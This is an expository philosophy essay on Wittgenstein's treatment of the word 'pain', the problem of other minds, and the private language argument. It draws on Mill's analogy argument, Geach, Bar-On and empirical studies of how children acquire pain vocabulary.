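# Wittgenstein on the Word "Pain", Private Language and the Problem of Other Minds

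## What is the problem of other minds?

The problem of other minds is the question of how we can know that other people have thoughts and feelings. We see what other people do and hear what they say, and hardly anyone seriously doubts that they also hope, worry and suffer. But philosophers have found it hard to say what justifies this certainty. John Stuart Mill gave the best-known answer in 1865, and philosophers have argued about it ever since.

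The debate changed direction in the mid-twentieth century, largely because of Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), an Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge. In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein examined how a word like "pain" comes to have meaning. Some of his readers concluded that general doubt about other people's minds makes no sense once we understand how such words work. Others think the doubt remains or returns in a different form.

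A man sitting by a playground sees a child fall, cry and hold her knee. If someone asked him whether she was in pain, he would say that of course she was. The problem of other minds is to explain how he knows this.

### Doubt and the source of knowledge

This question has an everyday sense. Children sometimes cry for attention, and the man may wonder whether this one is pretending. He can usually find out by looking at her knee or by watching what she does when she thinks nobody is looking. In doing so, he assumes that some children really are in pain and that he can often tell which.

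Radical doubt extends to whether anyone else has ever felt anything. The bodies around a person may walk, talk and cry with no feeling at all. The view that one is the only being who feels anything is called solipsism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* traces this kind of doubt to René Descartes, who began from the fact that the senses sometimes deceive us, then considered that he might be dreaming, and finally imagined an evil demon deceiving him about the entire external world. In the version for other minds, the demon has surrounded a person with "zombies", the philosophers' term for beings that behave as we do but feel nothing. Seeing a child's grazed knee doesn't remove the doubt, because a zombie child would have a grazed knee too.

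The man could put both doubts aside and still be puzzled about where his knowledge comes from. J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, started his 1946 discussion by asking how we know that another person is angry, and he kept this apart from the question whether we ever know it. Gomes (2017), in *Perception, Evidence, and Our Expressive Knowledge of Others' Minds*, turns the puzzle into three claims that cannot all be true:

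1. If you know something, there is a means by which you know it.
2. There is no means by which one can know truths about another person's mind.
3. We know truths about other people's minds.

Rejecting the third claim means accepting scepticism, and the first seems nearly obvious. That leaves the second, and anyone who rejects it must explain what the means is. Gomes thinks this is a better candidate for *the* problem of other minds than any worry about error, because worries about error arise everywhere. I might be hallucinating the playground, or the world might have begun five minutes ago, complete with my memories. *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others Minds* (2025) agrees with Gomes. The usual reason for accepting the second claim is that we know our own pains in a different way from other people's.

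### The asymmetry between my pain and yours

When the man bangs his own knee, he knows directly that he is in pain, without inferring it from his wincing. With the child, he relies on her tears, the hand on her knee and whatever she tells him. The previous version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* describes this asymmetry by saying that each of us sometimes knows directly that we are in a certain mental state, but never knows directly that somebody else is. There seems to be a distance between what the man observes of the child and what she feels, which we can call the epistemic gap.

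Even an instrument better than our senses would not close the gap. Suppose a machine connects the man to the child's mental states and he feels a pain in the knee. He now knows directly that there is a pain, because he feels it, but not that *she* is feeling one. For him to know that directly, according to the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the pain would have to come with a kind of label guaranteeing that it belonged to someone else. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer remarked that telepathy is in this respect "no better than the telephone". He also compared other minds with the past. I missed the Battle of Hastings only because I was born too late, but it is no accident that I am not someone else.

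The asymmetry concerns only direct knowledge, and people know a great deal indirectly. Some philosophers also deny that the asymmetry is deep. Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher of Wittgenstein's generation, held that the ways we find out about ourselves and about others differ only in degree, and other philosophers maintain that we can simply see that someone is in pain. Philosophers who accept that it is deep have to explain how the man can tell from the crying that someone is in pain, and the traditional explanation is that he infers it.

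### The argument from analogy

Mill's idea was that each of us finds in our own life a regular series of events. It begins with something happening to the body, continues with a feeling and ends with outward behaviour. For the man on the bench, the argument would go as follows:

1. In my own case, injury to my body causes pain, and pain causes me to cry out and hold the place that hurts.
2. The child has a body like mine.
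3. She has just injured her knee, and she is crying and holding it.
4. So, probably, she has the middle link of the series as well: she is in pain.

The man observes the first and last links in her case and infers the middle one, which he cannot observe. Mill thought the alternative was for the man to treat her as an automaton, which would mean giving up, for her alone, a generalisation he knows to hold for himself. Mill considered this reasoning as respectable as Isaac Newton's inference that the force that pulls an apple to the ground also keeps the planets in their orbits. Newton did not have to rule out every other force, because this one was enough to explain the orbits.

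The most common complaint is that the argument generalises from a single case. The philosopher John Dupré, quoted by Benham in *Analogies and Other Minds*, compares it to seeing a radio for the first time and concluding that all hard rectangular objects make noises. We do not trust such inferences because we have no reason to think the one case we have seen is typical, and the sceptic's question is whether I am typical in having feelings.

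Ayer tried to defend the argument by increasing the number of cases. The man has hurt himself hundreds of times, in many places and circumstances, so he has hundreds of correlations between pain and behaviour. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson, who defended the argument from analogy in a 1972 paper, thought this defence was a mistake. Even in the man's own life, not every piece of behaviour comes with a mental state. The most he could conclude from these correlations is that much human behaviour is accompanied by mental states. That could be true even if some human bodies, including the child's, never had a feeling.

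Hyslop and Jackson accepted that the argument rests on only one case, the person's own, but denied that this matters. More cases are needed only when one is not enough to establish that one thing causes another, and they thought a person's own experience is enough. Hyslop later changed which causal link the argument should use. Reasoning from a child's crying back to a pain relies on the principle that like effects have like causes, which is unreliable, since her crying might have a purely physical cause. It is safer to reason from cause to effect. A man who does this supposes that some state of his body, presumably of his brain, causes his pain, and infers that a similar state in the child causes pain in her. This needs only the principle that like causes have like effects, on which most of science depends.

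This seems to me to answer the complaint about numbers. Benham reaches a similar result by arguing that the strength of an analogy depends on how similar the two things are in relevant respects. Chemists, for example, draw conclusions about gold in general from one lump. But they have independent grounds for thinking that lumps of gold are alike, while the man has no such grounds for thinking that people are alike in having feelings. Robert Pargetter, an Australian philosopher, pressed a version of this worry. All the evidence concerns my own pains and the conclusion concerns other people's, and it is hard to call that difference irrelevant without assuming what the argument is meant to show. Benham accepts that the question of relevance remains open.

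A separate objection is that nobody could ever check the conclusion. John Wisdom, a Cambridge philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, compared the argument to inferring from lights behind the blinds and the clatter of cups that the neighbours are having tea. In that case one could cross the street and look. There is no comparable way to check the conclusion about the child, and as the example of telepathy showed, the obstacle is logical. The young Ayer concluded that "no argument can render probable a completely unverifiable hypothesis."

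Hyslop and Jackson doubted that the impossibility of checking was relevant. If the man could check, he might find a pain or find none, so the chance of confirming the conclusion comes with an equal chance of refuting it. The two cancel out, and the evidence is as strong as before. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that science has many hypotheses that nobody will ever check directly. These replies are convincing unless one believes, as Ayer did at the time, that a statement about the world is meaningless if no experience could count for or against it. An MIT seminar handout, *PASS symposium on Other Minds* (2003), also describes Wisdom's objection as mistaken.

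So the argument survives its two traditional objections better than its reputation suggests. Wittgenstein's student Norman Malcolm raised a further objection to the words "in my own case" in the first premise. His objection depends on whether anyone could learn what pain is from their own case alone.

### The argument from best explanation

Many philosophers have preferred an argument that does not start from one's own case. Physicists believe in electrons, which nobody can see, because electrons explain what we do see. In a 1984 paper, Pargetter proposed that we believe in other minds for the same kind of reason. *The Hypothesis of Other Minds* (Stemmer, 1987) reports his example of a man with a deep cut in his hand who is pale, clutches the hand, groans and says that it hurts. The best explanation is that he is in pain. Pargetter considered some rival explanations, such as that God is working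 other people like puppets, or that I am the only person whose behaviour has mental causes, and found them implausible.

This reasoning has become very popular. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in 1996 that it seems "as good a solution" to the problem "as we are going to get". The reasoning also extends more easily to animals and to people who behave unusually, because it does not require them to resemble me.

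It is less clear that pain is the best explanation. Stemmer objected that any full account of the injured man must mention his nervous system, since cutting certain nerves often reduces the groaning. But neural states alone can then explain all the behaviour. A hypothesis with only neural states is simpler than one with neural states and pains, and it predicts the same observations. One could reply that pains are identical to neural states, so there is nothing extra to remove. The man on the bench could instead reply that he knows there is pain as well as neural activity in his own body, but this brings back the appeal to his own case, which Pargetter had hoped to avoid.

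Andrew Melnyk argued in 1994 that the appeal to one's own experience was unavoidable anyway. Ordinary people know nothing about neurons, and the gross behaviour they can observe is not enough evidence without some reference to their own experience. The difficulty is clearest with the hurtfulness of pain. From the child's crying and clutching, the man can infer that something inside her is causing this behaviour, but not that it *hurts*. He adds that from his acquaintance with his own pains, whereas a physicist needs no inner acquaintance with electrons. Melnyk suggested that a complete response would have to combine more than one approach. If he is right, the argument that was supposed to replace Mill's first premise still depends on it.

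### The conceptual problem

Both arguments also assume that the man can already think of a pain that is not his, since otherwise he could not infer that the child is in pain. The conceptual problem of other minds is how anyone can even think of a thought or feeling that is not their own, while the epistemological problem is how anyone can know that other people have thoughts and feelings. Gomes (2011), in *Is There a Problem of Other Minds?*, calls the conceptual problem the more basic of the two, because nobody can know what they cannot think. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel considered it the interesting one. It goes back to §302 of the *Investigations*, where Wittgenstein remarks that imagining someone else's pain on the model of one's own is "none too easy a thing to do", because I would have to imagine a pain I do not feel on the model of a pain I do feel.

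Some philosophers try to solve these problems. Mill and Pargetter, for example, accept the man's question as it stands and try to give him good grounds for his belief about the child. Others try to dissolve the problems by showing that the question rests on a confusion and so needs no answer. Some followers of Wittgenstein think that once we see how we are able to think about other people's pain, we have no grounds left for radical doubt.

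A critic may reply that the problem has only changed form. Even if "pain" is a word we all share, and it applies to the child exactly as it applies to the man, the sceptic can use that word to ask whether anyone else is ever in pain. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that understanding a concept is different from knowing that something falls under it. Stanley Cavell, an American philosopher who wrote at length about Wittgenstein, located the problem elsewhere. He thought that the sceptic has a genuine concern but mistakes it for one about knowledge, when it is really about how we respond to other people.

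### Wittgenstein's *Investigations* and its target

Most of the *Investigations* consists of numbered remarks, some only a sentence long, in which Wittgenstein takes up a topic, drops it and comes back to it later. Many of them read like a conversation. One voice, often in quotation marks, says what a philosopher feels inclined to say, and another questions it, offers an example or makes fun of it. In §282, for instance, one voice protests that in a fairy tale even a pot can see and hear, and the other replies that it can also talk. So a sentence from the book may state a view that Wittgenstein is examining but does not hold.

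Readers disagree about what Wittgenstein was trying to achieve. In §464 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he says he wants to teach us "to pass from unobvious nonsense to obvious nonsense", and some interpreters take this to mean that he offers no theories of his own and only helps us out of confusions. Others find positive views about language and mind in the book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* warns that every reading of the remarks on private language, including its own, is controversial.

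Scholars agree more about the view Wittgenstein was attacking, that a word like "pain" names an inner item that only the speaker can inspect. John Locke gave an early version in 1689, holding that words stand primarily for ideas in the speaker's own mind, where nobody else can see them. Bertrand Russell, Wittgenstein's former teacher, took the idea further in his 1918 lectures on logical atomism. He held that you can name only what you are acquainted with, and that acquaintance with a thing is all you need to understand its name completely. He counted our own momentary sense experiences among the things we are acquainted with. He accepted that the vocabulary of a logically perfect language would therefore be "very largely private to one speaker".

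On this picture, which is very natural for pain, I attach the word "pain" to what I feel, and from then on the feeling settles what the word means. The man on the bench would then have attached the word to his pains and the child to hers, and neither could look at what the other had named. It would also be hard to see how anyone could have taught the child the word.

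## How does a child learn the word "pain"?

In §244 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) asks how words refer to sensations, which he treats as the same question as how a human being learns what a word like "pain" means. In the "one possibility" he describes, a child hurts himself and cries, and adults talk to him and teach him exclamations and, later, sentences. The child learns to say "ouch", and eventually "my knee hurts", where he once only cried. Wittgenstein calls this "new pain-behaviour", which groups the words with crying, wincing and holding the hurt place.

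### From crying to talking

A mother can teach her child the word "pain" without looking inside him, because she can start from his crying, which she can hear. The child expresses his pain before he can talk, and she teaches him to express it in words. Wittgenstein assumes that she can usually tell when her child is hurt, which a sceptic about other minds would not accept. He says in §5 that teaching at this age is training rather than explanation, and in §6 that the child cannot yet ask what a thing's name is.

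An imagined objector asks whether this makes "pain" really mean crying. Wittgenstein answers that, on the contrary, "the verbal expression of pain replaces crying and does not describe ..." A nod can replace the word "yes" in the same way, without describing it. Wittgenstein is denying that "I am in pain" is a statement about the speaker's crying or other behaviour. He has not said that the words describe nothing at all.

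In §245 Wittgenstein asks how he could even try to use language to get between pain and its expression. His point seems to be that a hurt child cries out without first observing a pain and choosing a suitable noise. If words replace the cry, the child need not observe anything before speaking either.

Williams (2024), in *The Bridge from Language to Mind*, describes the lesson in more detail. A child who has cut his hand cries and looks at it. An adult looks at the child and says "booboo". The child looks at his hand and repeats the word, and the adult looks at the hand and says it again. On her reading, a cry does not refer to anything. The word comes to refer to pain because the child learns it in a practice that he shares with other people. Once he has mastered "it hurts", he can say so without crying.

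But the child and the adult are both looking at a cut hand, and a cut is not a pain. A child could easily take "booboo" as a name for cuts and bruises, which is how many English-speaking parents use it. To learn a word for pain, he has to stop applying it to a cut that no longer hurts and start applying it to a stomach ache, where there is nothing to see. Pointing alone cannot teach him this. Wittgenstein says more generally in §6 that the same pointing, combined with different training, would have produced a quite different understanding.

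Wittgenstein offers the example as "one possibility", which limits what it can show. His opponent thinks that a word for a sensation *must* get its meaning from the speaker's inward attention, and one workable alternative is enough to refute that. But it does not show that all children learn this way, or that a word could not also get its meaning from inward attention.

### Why nobody doubts their own pain

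Philosophers call an utterance like "I am in pain" an avowal when the speaker makes it in the first person and the present tense, without observing himself or inferring anything. "She is in pain" is not an avowal, because the man by the playground bases it on what he sees. "I was in pain on Tuesday" is not one either, because it relies on memory. If avowals take the place of cries, we would expect them to share some features of cries. A cry can be insincere but not mistaken, and we don't ask a crying child for evidence that he is in pain.

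In §246, Wittgenstein rejects the claim that only I can know whether I am really in pain, while other people can only guess. He says it is wrong in one way and nonsense in another. It is wrong because, as we ordinarily use the word "know", other people very often know when I am in pain. It is nonsense because nobody can say of me that I *know* I am in pain, except perhaps as a joke. He asks what that would mean "except perhaps that I am in pain".

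His reason is that we normally talk of knowledge where there is something to find out. The man can wonder whether the child is in pain, look at her knee and turn out to be wrong. He has his own pains, but he does not find out about them at all. In §247 Wittgenstein does allow a harmless use of "only you can know", which he applies to intentions and which means that it would make no sense for you to express uncertainty.

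In §288 Wittgenstein imagines someone who says he does not know whether what he has is a pain or something else. We would suppose that he had not learned the English word, and we might prick him with a pin and tell him that this is pain. His later use of the word would show whether he had understood. But if he answered that he knew what "pain" meant and was only unsure whether *this* was pain, Wittgenstein thinks we could only shake our heads, as we would at a man who seriously claimed to remember what he believed before he was born.

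Wittgenstein suggests that doubting whether my sensation is pain looks sensible only if we leave out the behaviour that normally goes with the word. I would then need some mark to recognise the sensation by, and I might misread that mark. In §290 he says that I do not identify my sensation by criteria but repeat an expression, and that this is where the language-game begins. A language-game is a practice made up of words and what people do in using them. In §289 he adds that a person may have a right to use a word without having a justification for it.

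Vaaja, in *Wittgenstein's "Inner and Outer"*, takes the point to be about grammar, Wittgenstein's word for the rules that govern how we use an expression. We do not count anything as a mistake about our own pains, and this is not because we observe them unusually reliably. We do question people's sincerity, so if the child says her knee hurts, the man may suspect her of pretending, but not of mistaking a tickle for a pain.

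This seems right about a badly grazed knee, but less obviously right about faint or unusual sensations. A patient at the dentist may honestly hesitate between "pain" and "pressure". A follower of Wittgenstein can say that the patient is unsure which word to use, not ignorant of any fact. But if the patient says "pain" and then tells the dentist he was wrong, the follower needs an argument to show that the patient wasn't wrong.

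### Avowals as reports

The traditional view is that people are rarely or never wrong about their own pains because they are well placed to know about them. On this view, a person becomes aware of a pain by introspection, the ability to attend to what is going on in his own mind, and he says "I am in pain" to report what he has found. Locke compared this ability to a sense. The philosopher David Armstrong went further in 1968 and proposed that in introspection one part of the brain scans another. His account allows for mistakes, since any scanner can go wrong. Philosophers closer to Russell hold that we are directly acquainted with our pains, which leaves no room for error.

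The introspective view has some clear advantages. A man can notice that his back hurts without saying or doing anything. A footballer may become aware of a bruise only after the match, and we naturally say that he has then found out something about himself. There is also a simpler explanation for why "I know I am in pain" seems like nonsense. Paul Grice, an Oxford philosopher, pointed out that a true remark can sound odd because it is too obvious to be worth making. If six people in a waiting room are in pain, it certainly seems true that all six know it.

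Avowals differ from other reports, though, in that we do not rank people by how well they can tell whether they are in agony. We do trust some people's reports of what they see or hear more than others', because they have sharper eyes or a better ear. This difference is a little surprising on Armstrong's theory but expected on Wittgenstein's account. A philosopher who believes in direct acquaintance can reply that nothing stands between a person and his pain, so no one could be better than anyone else at telling whether he is in pain.

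### Geach's objection

If avowals do the work of cries, it is tempting to conclude that they do no other work, so that "I am in pain" is no more true or false than "ouch". This is a simple form of expressivism, the view that such utterances express a state of mind and do not state anything about it. The British philosopher Peter Geach, in papers published in 1960 and 1965, showed what is wrong with theories of this type. He was mainly thinking of theories of moral language, such as the view that to call an act bad is to condemn it, but his argument works equally well for pain:

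1. If I am in pain, I will rest.
2. I am in pain.
3. So, I will rest.

The argument is obviously valid, which requires "I am in pain" to mean the same thing in both premises. A woman who asserts the first premise is not crying out. She may feel perfectly well and be planning the week after her operation. So the meaning of "I am in pain" in the first premise cannot consist in its replacing a cry, and since it means the same in the second premise, its meaning cannot consist in that in the second premise either.

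We can run the same test with other sentences. "I am not in pain" does not replace a cry, and neither does "Will I be in pain?" When the child says "I am in pain" and the man says "She is in pain", what they say is true in exactly the same circumstances. "Ouch" cannot be negated, turned into a question, or be true or false, and "If ouch, I will rest" is ungrammatical.

This refutes simple expressivism, but it is less clear that it refutes Wittgenstein, who said only that the words do not describe *crying*. In §290 an objector suggests that the language-game begins with a sensation, which the speaker then describes. Wittgenstein does not flatly deny this, but he warns that the word "describe" may mislead us, because describing one's state of mind is a different activity from describing one's room. On Vaaja's reading, Wittgenstein holds in the later remarks that talk about one's own experience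 can express, describe or do something in between.

### Expressing and stating at once

The philosopher Dorit Bar-On developed this possibility, first with Douglas Long in 2001 and then in her book *Speaking My Mind* (2004). She points out that we use "express" in more than one sense. A person can express a feeling by groaning, smiling or speaking, while a sentence expresses a proposition, which is true or false. When the child says "I am in pain", she expresses her pain, just as she would by groaning, and her sentence states that she is in pain. Likewise, someone who says "I'm so glad to see you" expresses her gladness and says something that would be false if she were not glad.

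This answers Geach's argument. The sentence states the same thing in both premises, so the conclusion follows. The only difference is that a speaker may be expressing a pain in asserting the second premise, but not in asserting the first. Wittgenstein had noticed the ambiguity himself, and in §317 he calls it a misleading parallel to say that a cry expresses pain and a sentence expresses a thought.

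On Bar-On's account, however, the likeness between an avowal and a cry explains why we do not ask people for evidence of their pains, but no longer explains what the words mean. "I am in pain" keeps its full meaning in a conditional, where nobody is expressing any pain, so the meaning must come from something other than the act of expression. A defender of introspection could accept everything Bar-On says about that act and still hold that the word "pain" gets its meaning from what the speaker feels. Bar-On also allows that people know about their own pains, which Wittgenstein resisted in §246.

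### Children's first words for pain

Elizabeth Stanford, then a graduate student at the University of British Columbia, searched a large database of recorded child language for pain words used by children between 12 and 108 months old. *E I E I Ouch!* (Smishek, 2005) reports that the most frequent were "hurt", "ouch" and "ow", and that children very rarely said "ache", "sore" or "pain". "Ouch" appeared earliest, at 17 months, and "pain" latest, at 72 months.

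More recent work supports the order but not all of the dates. In *Scoping Review of Children's Pain Vocabulary*, Johnson, Boshoff and Bornman (2018) collected 17 studies of 2,683 children and listed 60 pain-related words. They put the first use of "pain" at three years, citing a study that Stanford's group carried out with 246 typically developing children and 57 children with Down syndrome. The dates probably disagree because the word is rare. A recording captures only a small part of what a child says, so it may not include a rare word until long after the child has begun to use it. Children may take even longer to understand the word. According to *Bringing It All Together*, a review of research on how to measure children's satisfaction with pain treatment, most children understand "pain" by the age of six, but some still have difficulty at eleven.

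In *Ow!*, Stanford, Chambers and colleagues (2005) studied what children say when something hurts. They filmed 58 children, aged between four years eight months and six years three months, having a routine injection. Smishek reported that only 27 of them used words to express their pain, and that the most common by far was "ow!" But some of the children said "It doesn't hurt" or "I didn't cry!" Geach's objection relies on sentences of this kind. A child who says that something doesn't hurt is already using the word "hurt" to deny something, not to replace a cry.

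So the order in which children acquire these words fits §244 fairly well. Crying comes first, then exclamations and then sentences. The review *Communicating with Youth about Pain* adds that children talk about the pain of an injury slightly earlier than the pain of an illness. We would expect this if children learn these words more easily when they and an adult can look at the hurt place together, although a stomach ache may also just be vaguer than a grazed knee. In a review summarised by Wolters Kluwer (2016), Chan and von Baeyer found that words such as "ow" appear at about 18 months, but that most children cannot accurately describe the causes and intensity of pain until they are five.

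None of this shows how the words get their meaning. Someone who thinks that a child attaches "hurt" to an inner feeling would predict the same order, since babies feel pain before they can speak and short exclamations are easier to say than sentences. To test whether words replace crying, researchers would have to follow individual children and see whether they cry less as they talk more. Words don't replace crying completely. Most of the children interviewed for *A qualitative exploration of the phenomenology of pain in children* were comfortable describing their pain in words, but five said they also cried and three said they screamed.

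The dates also suggest that Wittgenstein's example suits "ouch" better than "pain". A child who first says "pain" at three or six has been saying "hurt" for years, and an adult could explain the new word using the old one. This is not a serious problem for Wittgenstein, who was interested in how any word for the sensation could be learned in the first place.

### People who feel little or no pain

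People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, have felt little or no pain from burns, cuts or broken bones since birth. If each of us learned what "pain" means from our own pains, we would expect them to have trouble with the word. In §315 Wittgenstein asks whether someone who had never felt pain could understand the word, and whether experience could teach us the answer.

In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) compared people who had the condition with a control group. The two groups gave similar ratings when asked how much painful situations described in words would hurt, and they were about equally inclined to see pain in facial expressions. But when they watched video clips of people getting hurt without any visible or audible reaction, the patients' pain ratings were significantly lower and varied more, and the clips upset them less.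 Among the patients, but not the control group, judgements of pain were strongly related to empathy.

Danziger later scanned the brains of people with the condition while they watched others in pain. According to *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, both the patients and the control group showed activity in two regions that respond to observed pain, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex. The British Psychological Society reported that the more empathetic patients showed more activity in areas that help people take another person's perspective. Danziger and his colleagues suggested that this activity might make up for the patients' inability to simulate what the pain feels like.

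These people can evidently use the word "pain" competently without having felt much pain. A philosopher who thinks that each of us learns the meaning from our own case can reply that they are like someone blind from birth, who can say correctly that ripe tomatoes are red but in one sense does not know what red is. The ratings cannot settle whether this comparison holds, because they only measure how well the patients use the word. The condition had also deprived the patients of most ordinary pains but not necessarily all, so they do not quite match the case in §315.

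She might also point to the silent video clips, where the patients' lack of pain did make a difference. But people can underestimate a pain and still understand the word, just as a man may understand the statement that childbirth hurts without knowing how much it hurts.

The findings also fit poorly with §244 if we read it as an account of how everyone learns the word "pain". People who have rarely cried in pain have few cries for the word to replace, so they must have learned it mostly from how other people talk and behave. This suggests that a person who has few natural expressions of pain can still learn the word, as long as the people around them have such expressions.

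### Learning and meaning

Even if §244 were right about every child, it might not tell us what "pain" means, because how someone came to understand a word is a separate question from what they understand by it. One child learns "hurt" from a grazed knee, another learns it from an injection, and a foreigner looks it up in a dictionary, but all of them can end up meaning the same thing. We can imagine a drug that gives an adult the whole of English overnight. She would understand "pain" the next morning, although nobody had ever taught her to say it instead of crying.

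Wittgenstein had said much the same in the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933–34. He called it a mere hypothesis that people need teaching to understand a language, and he thought it conceivable that someone might understand one without ever being taught. It is therefore surprising that in §244 he treats the question of how words refer to sensations as a question about learning.

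The most charitable explanation is that Wittgenstein was interested in what the child has to master. A teacher must be able to tell whether her pupil has got the word right, so asking what would satisfy her reminds us what we count as understanding it. The man in §288 shows whether he has understood the pinprick by how he goes on to use the word. So does the woman who took the drug. If she said "pain" when someone tickled her and "tickle" when she burned her hand, we would conclude that the drug had not worked.

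On this reading, a word's meaning depends on its use, not its history. Wittgenstein's opponent can agree that teachers have to judge by use, since they have nothing else to go on, but still deny that use is all there is to meaning. While the child was learning to say "it hurts" at the right moments, he may also have attached the word "pain" to a feeling that only he could know, and that feeling may be what he really means by the word. Wittgenstein has to show that attaching a word to such a feeling could not give it a meaning, and he tries to do so with the example of a man who keeps a diary of a sensation.

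## What is the argument against a private language?

In §243 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks whether there could be a private language, in which words for inner experiences refer to "what only the speaker can know". Nobody else could understand such a language, however long they studied the speaker. People who talk only to themselves do not have a private language in this sense, because an explorer who watched and listened to them might learn to translate what they say.

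A secret code is not a private language either, because only one person happens to understand the code, whereas nobody else could understand a private language. Samuel Pepys wrote his diary in shorthand and sometimes in code, but scholars have since deciphered it. *Discussions of a Private Language* (Munz, 2024) cites letters by Wittgenstein's friend and editor Rush Rhees, who recalled that Wittgenstein used to mention Pepys as an example of what he did *not* mean. Wittgenstein himself had written private remarks in code during the First World War. In his notebooks he also discusses a Robinson Crusoe who talks to himself on his island, and remarks that someone who watched Crusoe could have learned his language.

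Hardly any philosopher has set out to invent a private language, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on private language argues that many have relied on the possibility of one without noticing. Descartes thought he could doubt the whole physical world and still know what he was experiencing, so he must have thought he could pick out his experiences without relying on anything outside his mind. Mill assumes something similar in his argument from analogy, because he starts from what the man by the playground has learned about pain from his own case.

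### Two senses of "private"

People say that sensations are private, and if they are right, "pain" may already belong to a private language. Wittgenstein considers two things they could mean: that only I can know about my pain, and that only I can have it.

He had already replied to the first claim in §246, where he said that other people very often know when I am in pain. In §248 he compares "Sensations are private" to "One plays patience by oneself". Someone who says this about patience is explaining what kind of game it is, not reporting a barrier that keeps other players out. McGinn (1997), in *Wittgenstein and the Philosophical Investigations*, reads the remark about sensations the same way. Pain and crying do differ, but the difference lies in the grammar of the two words. For example, only other people can sensibly doubt that I am in pain. We go wrong when we explain this difference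 by saying that pain is an object only its owner can see.

Wittgenstein discusses the second claim in §253. If my neighbour and I both have a throbbing headache behind the left eye, we would ordinarily say that we have the same pain. An objector insists that the two pains are only alike and that nobody else can have mine. With chairs, we know how we might find out whether this is the one that stood here yesterday or another exactly like it. Wittgenstein asks how we would make that distinction for pains. Location is not always enough, because conjoined twins might feel pain in the very same place. He recalls a man who struck himself on the breast and said, "But surely another person can't have *this* pain!" We cannot settle whether there is one pain or two by stressing the word "this".

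One could reply that we count pains by counting the people who have them, as we do with sneezes. Nobody else can sneeze my sneeze, but other people can still know about it, have one just like it and understand the word "sneeze". If pains belong to their owners only in this way, ownership does not make "pain" a word that only I can understand.

### What it takes to name something

Someone who believes in a private language therefore cannot rely on our ordinary words for sensations. In §256 Wittgenstein points out that other people can understand these words because they are tied to natural expressions such as crying. He then imagines that I have sensations but no natural way of expressing them, and simply associate names with them. In §257 he imagines a world in which nobody groans or grimaces, so no adult could teach a child the word "toothache". Perhaps a child of genius could invent a name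 for the sensation himself.

Wittgenstein asks what this child would have done in "naming his pain". Near the beginning of the *Investigations*, he had argued that putting a label on a thing is not enough to name it. In §28 someone points to two nuts and says, "That is called 'two'." A learner might think that "two" is the name of this group of nuts. Saying "This *number* is called 'two'" would help only if the learner already understood the word "number". In §31 someone holds up a chess piece and says, "This is the king." These words explain how to use the piece only to someone who already knows what a piece in a game is.

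An objector replies in §33 that the learner only has to know what the teacher has in mind. Wittgenstein tells him to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, its colour and its number. The objector will say that he concentrated his attention on something different each time, and Wittgenstein asks how he did that. People attend to a colour in various ways, such as staring at it or holding up a hand to hide the outline, but none of these by itself means that they are pointing to the colour. According to §35, whether they are pointing to the colour depends on the circumstances, including what happened before and after.

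Wittgenstein's child genius has a toothache and makes a sound. The sound could name toothaches, pains of any kind, or anything unpleasant. We take it to name toothaches because we already have the word "pain" and know what sort of word the new one is. Wittgenstein says in §257 that the grammar of "pain" "indicates the post where the new word is stationed". But nobody has taught the child that grammar, and he cannot learn it from the toothache.

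### Three days of the diary

In §258 Wittgenstein sets this difficulty aside and lets the private speaker try. Suppose I want to record a certain sensation, so I write "S" in a calendar on every day I have it. I cannot define "S" in words or point to the sensation with my finger. But I can give myself a private ostensive definition by concentrating on the sensation while I write the sign, and so pointing to it inwardly, as it were.

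Wittgenstein asks what the ceremony is for, since a definition should fix the meaning of a sign. The diarist thinks he has done this by committing the connection between sign and sensation to memory. But committing it to memory can only mean that he will remember the connection *correctly* in the future, and he has "no criterion of correctness". We would like to say that "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct", but Wittgenstein concludes that this just means we cannot talk about "correct" here.

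This part of the argument takes up only a few lines, and an example covering three days of the diary makes it easier to follow.

- **Monday.** He has a sensation, concentrates on it and writes "S". Let us say that it was a dull throb in his left knee.
- **Tuesday.** He feels a dull throb in his right elbow. If "S" stands for dull throbs, he should write it again, but if it stands for feelings in the knee, he should not. On Monday he concentrated on a sensation that was dull, mild and in his knee, and concentrating on it did not tell him which of these things mattered. Today's sensation strikes him as the same, so he writes "S".
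- **Wednesday.** He feels a sharp stab in his left knee. It does not strike him as the same, so he leaves the day blank.

A second diarist could have exactly the same sensations and do the same thing on Monday, yet disagree about the later days. To her, the throb in the elbow seems different from Monday's sensation and the stab in the knee seems the same, so she leaves Tuesday blank and writes "S" on Wednesday. Nothing in Monday's ceremony makes one diarist right and the other wrong. Each wrote "S" when it seemed right, and we have found nothing else that being right could consist in.

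In the story, I made the diarists look better off than they are by describing their sensations with words like "dull" and "knee". Other people understand these words, so a private speaker is not entitled to them. In §261 Wittgenstein says the same about the word "sensation". It belongs to our common language, so anyone who calls "S" the name of a sensation needs a justification that everybody can understand. It would not help the diarist to say only that he has *something* when he writes "S", because "has" and "something" are common words too. Wittgenstein remarks that a philosopher in this position eventually wants just to make an inarticulate sound.

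A man who keeps a diary of robins writes "R" whenever he sees one. If he sees a chaffinch at dusk and writes "R", he has made a mistake, even if nobody ever finds out, because the word "robin" already applied to some birds and not to others. He could keep a diary of his headaches in the same way, since "headache" already has a meaning, but the private diarist has no word with an established meaning. Wittgenstein had stated the general point in §202, that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it, so nobody can obey a rule "privately".

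We could also ask the diarist on Tuesday what he means by "S". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry considers two answers. One is that he means the kind of sensation he is having now. But then "This is S" could not be false, and he would learn nothing about the sensation from it. It would at best be a new definition. Munz explains this with Wittgenstein's remark about colour samples. If we define "sepia" by a standard sample, we can use the sample to say that other things are sepia, but not to say what colour the sample itself is. In §279 Wittgenstein makes fun of a man who says he knows how tall he is and lays his hand on top of his head to show it.

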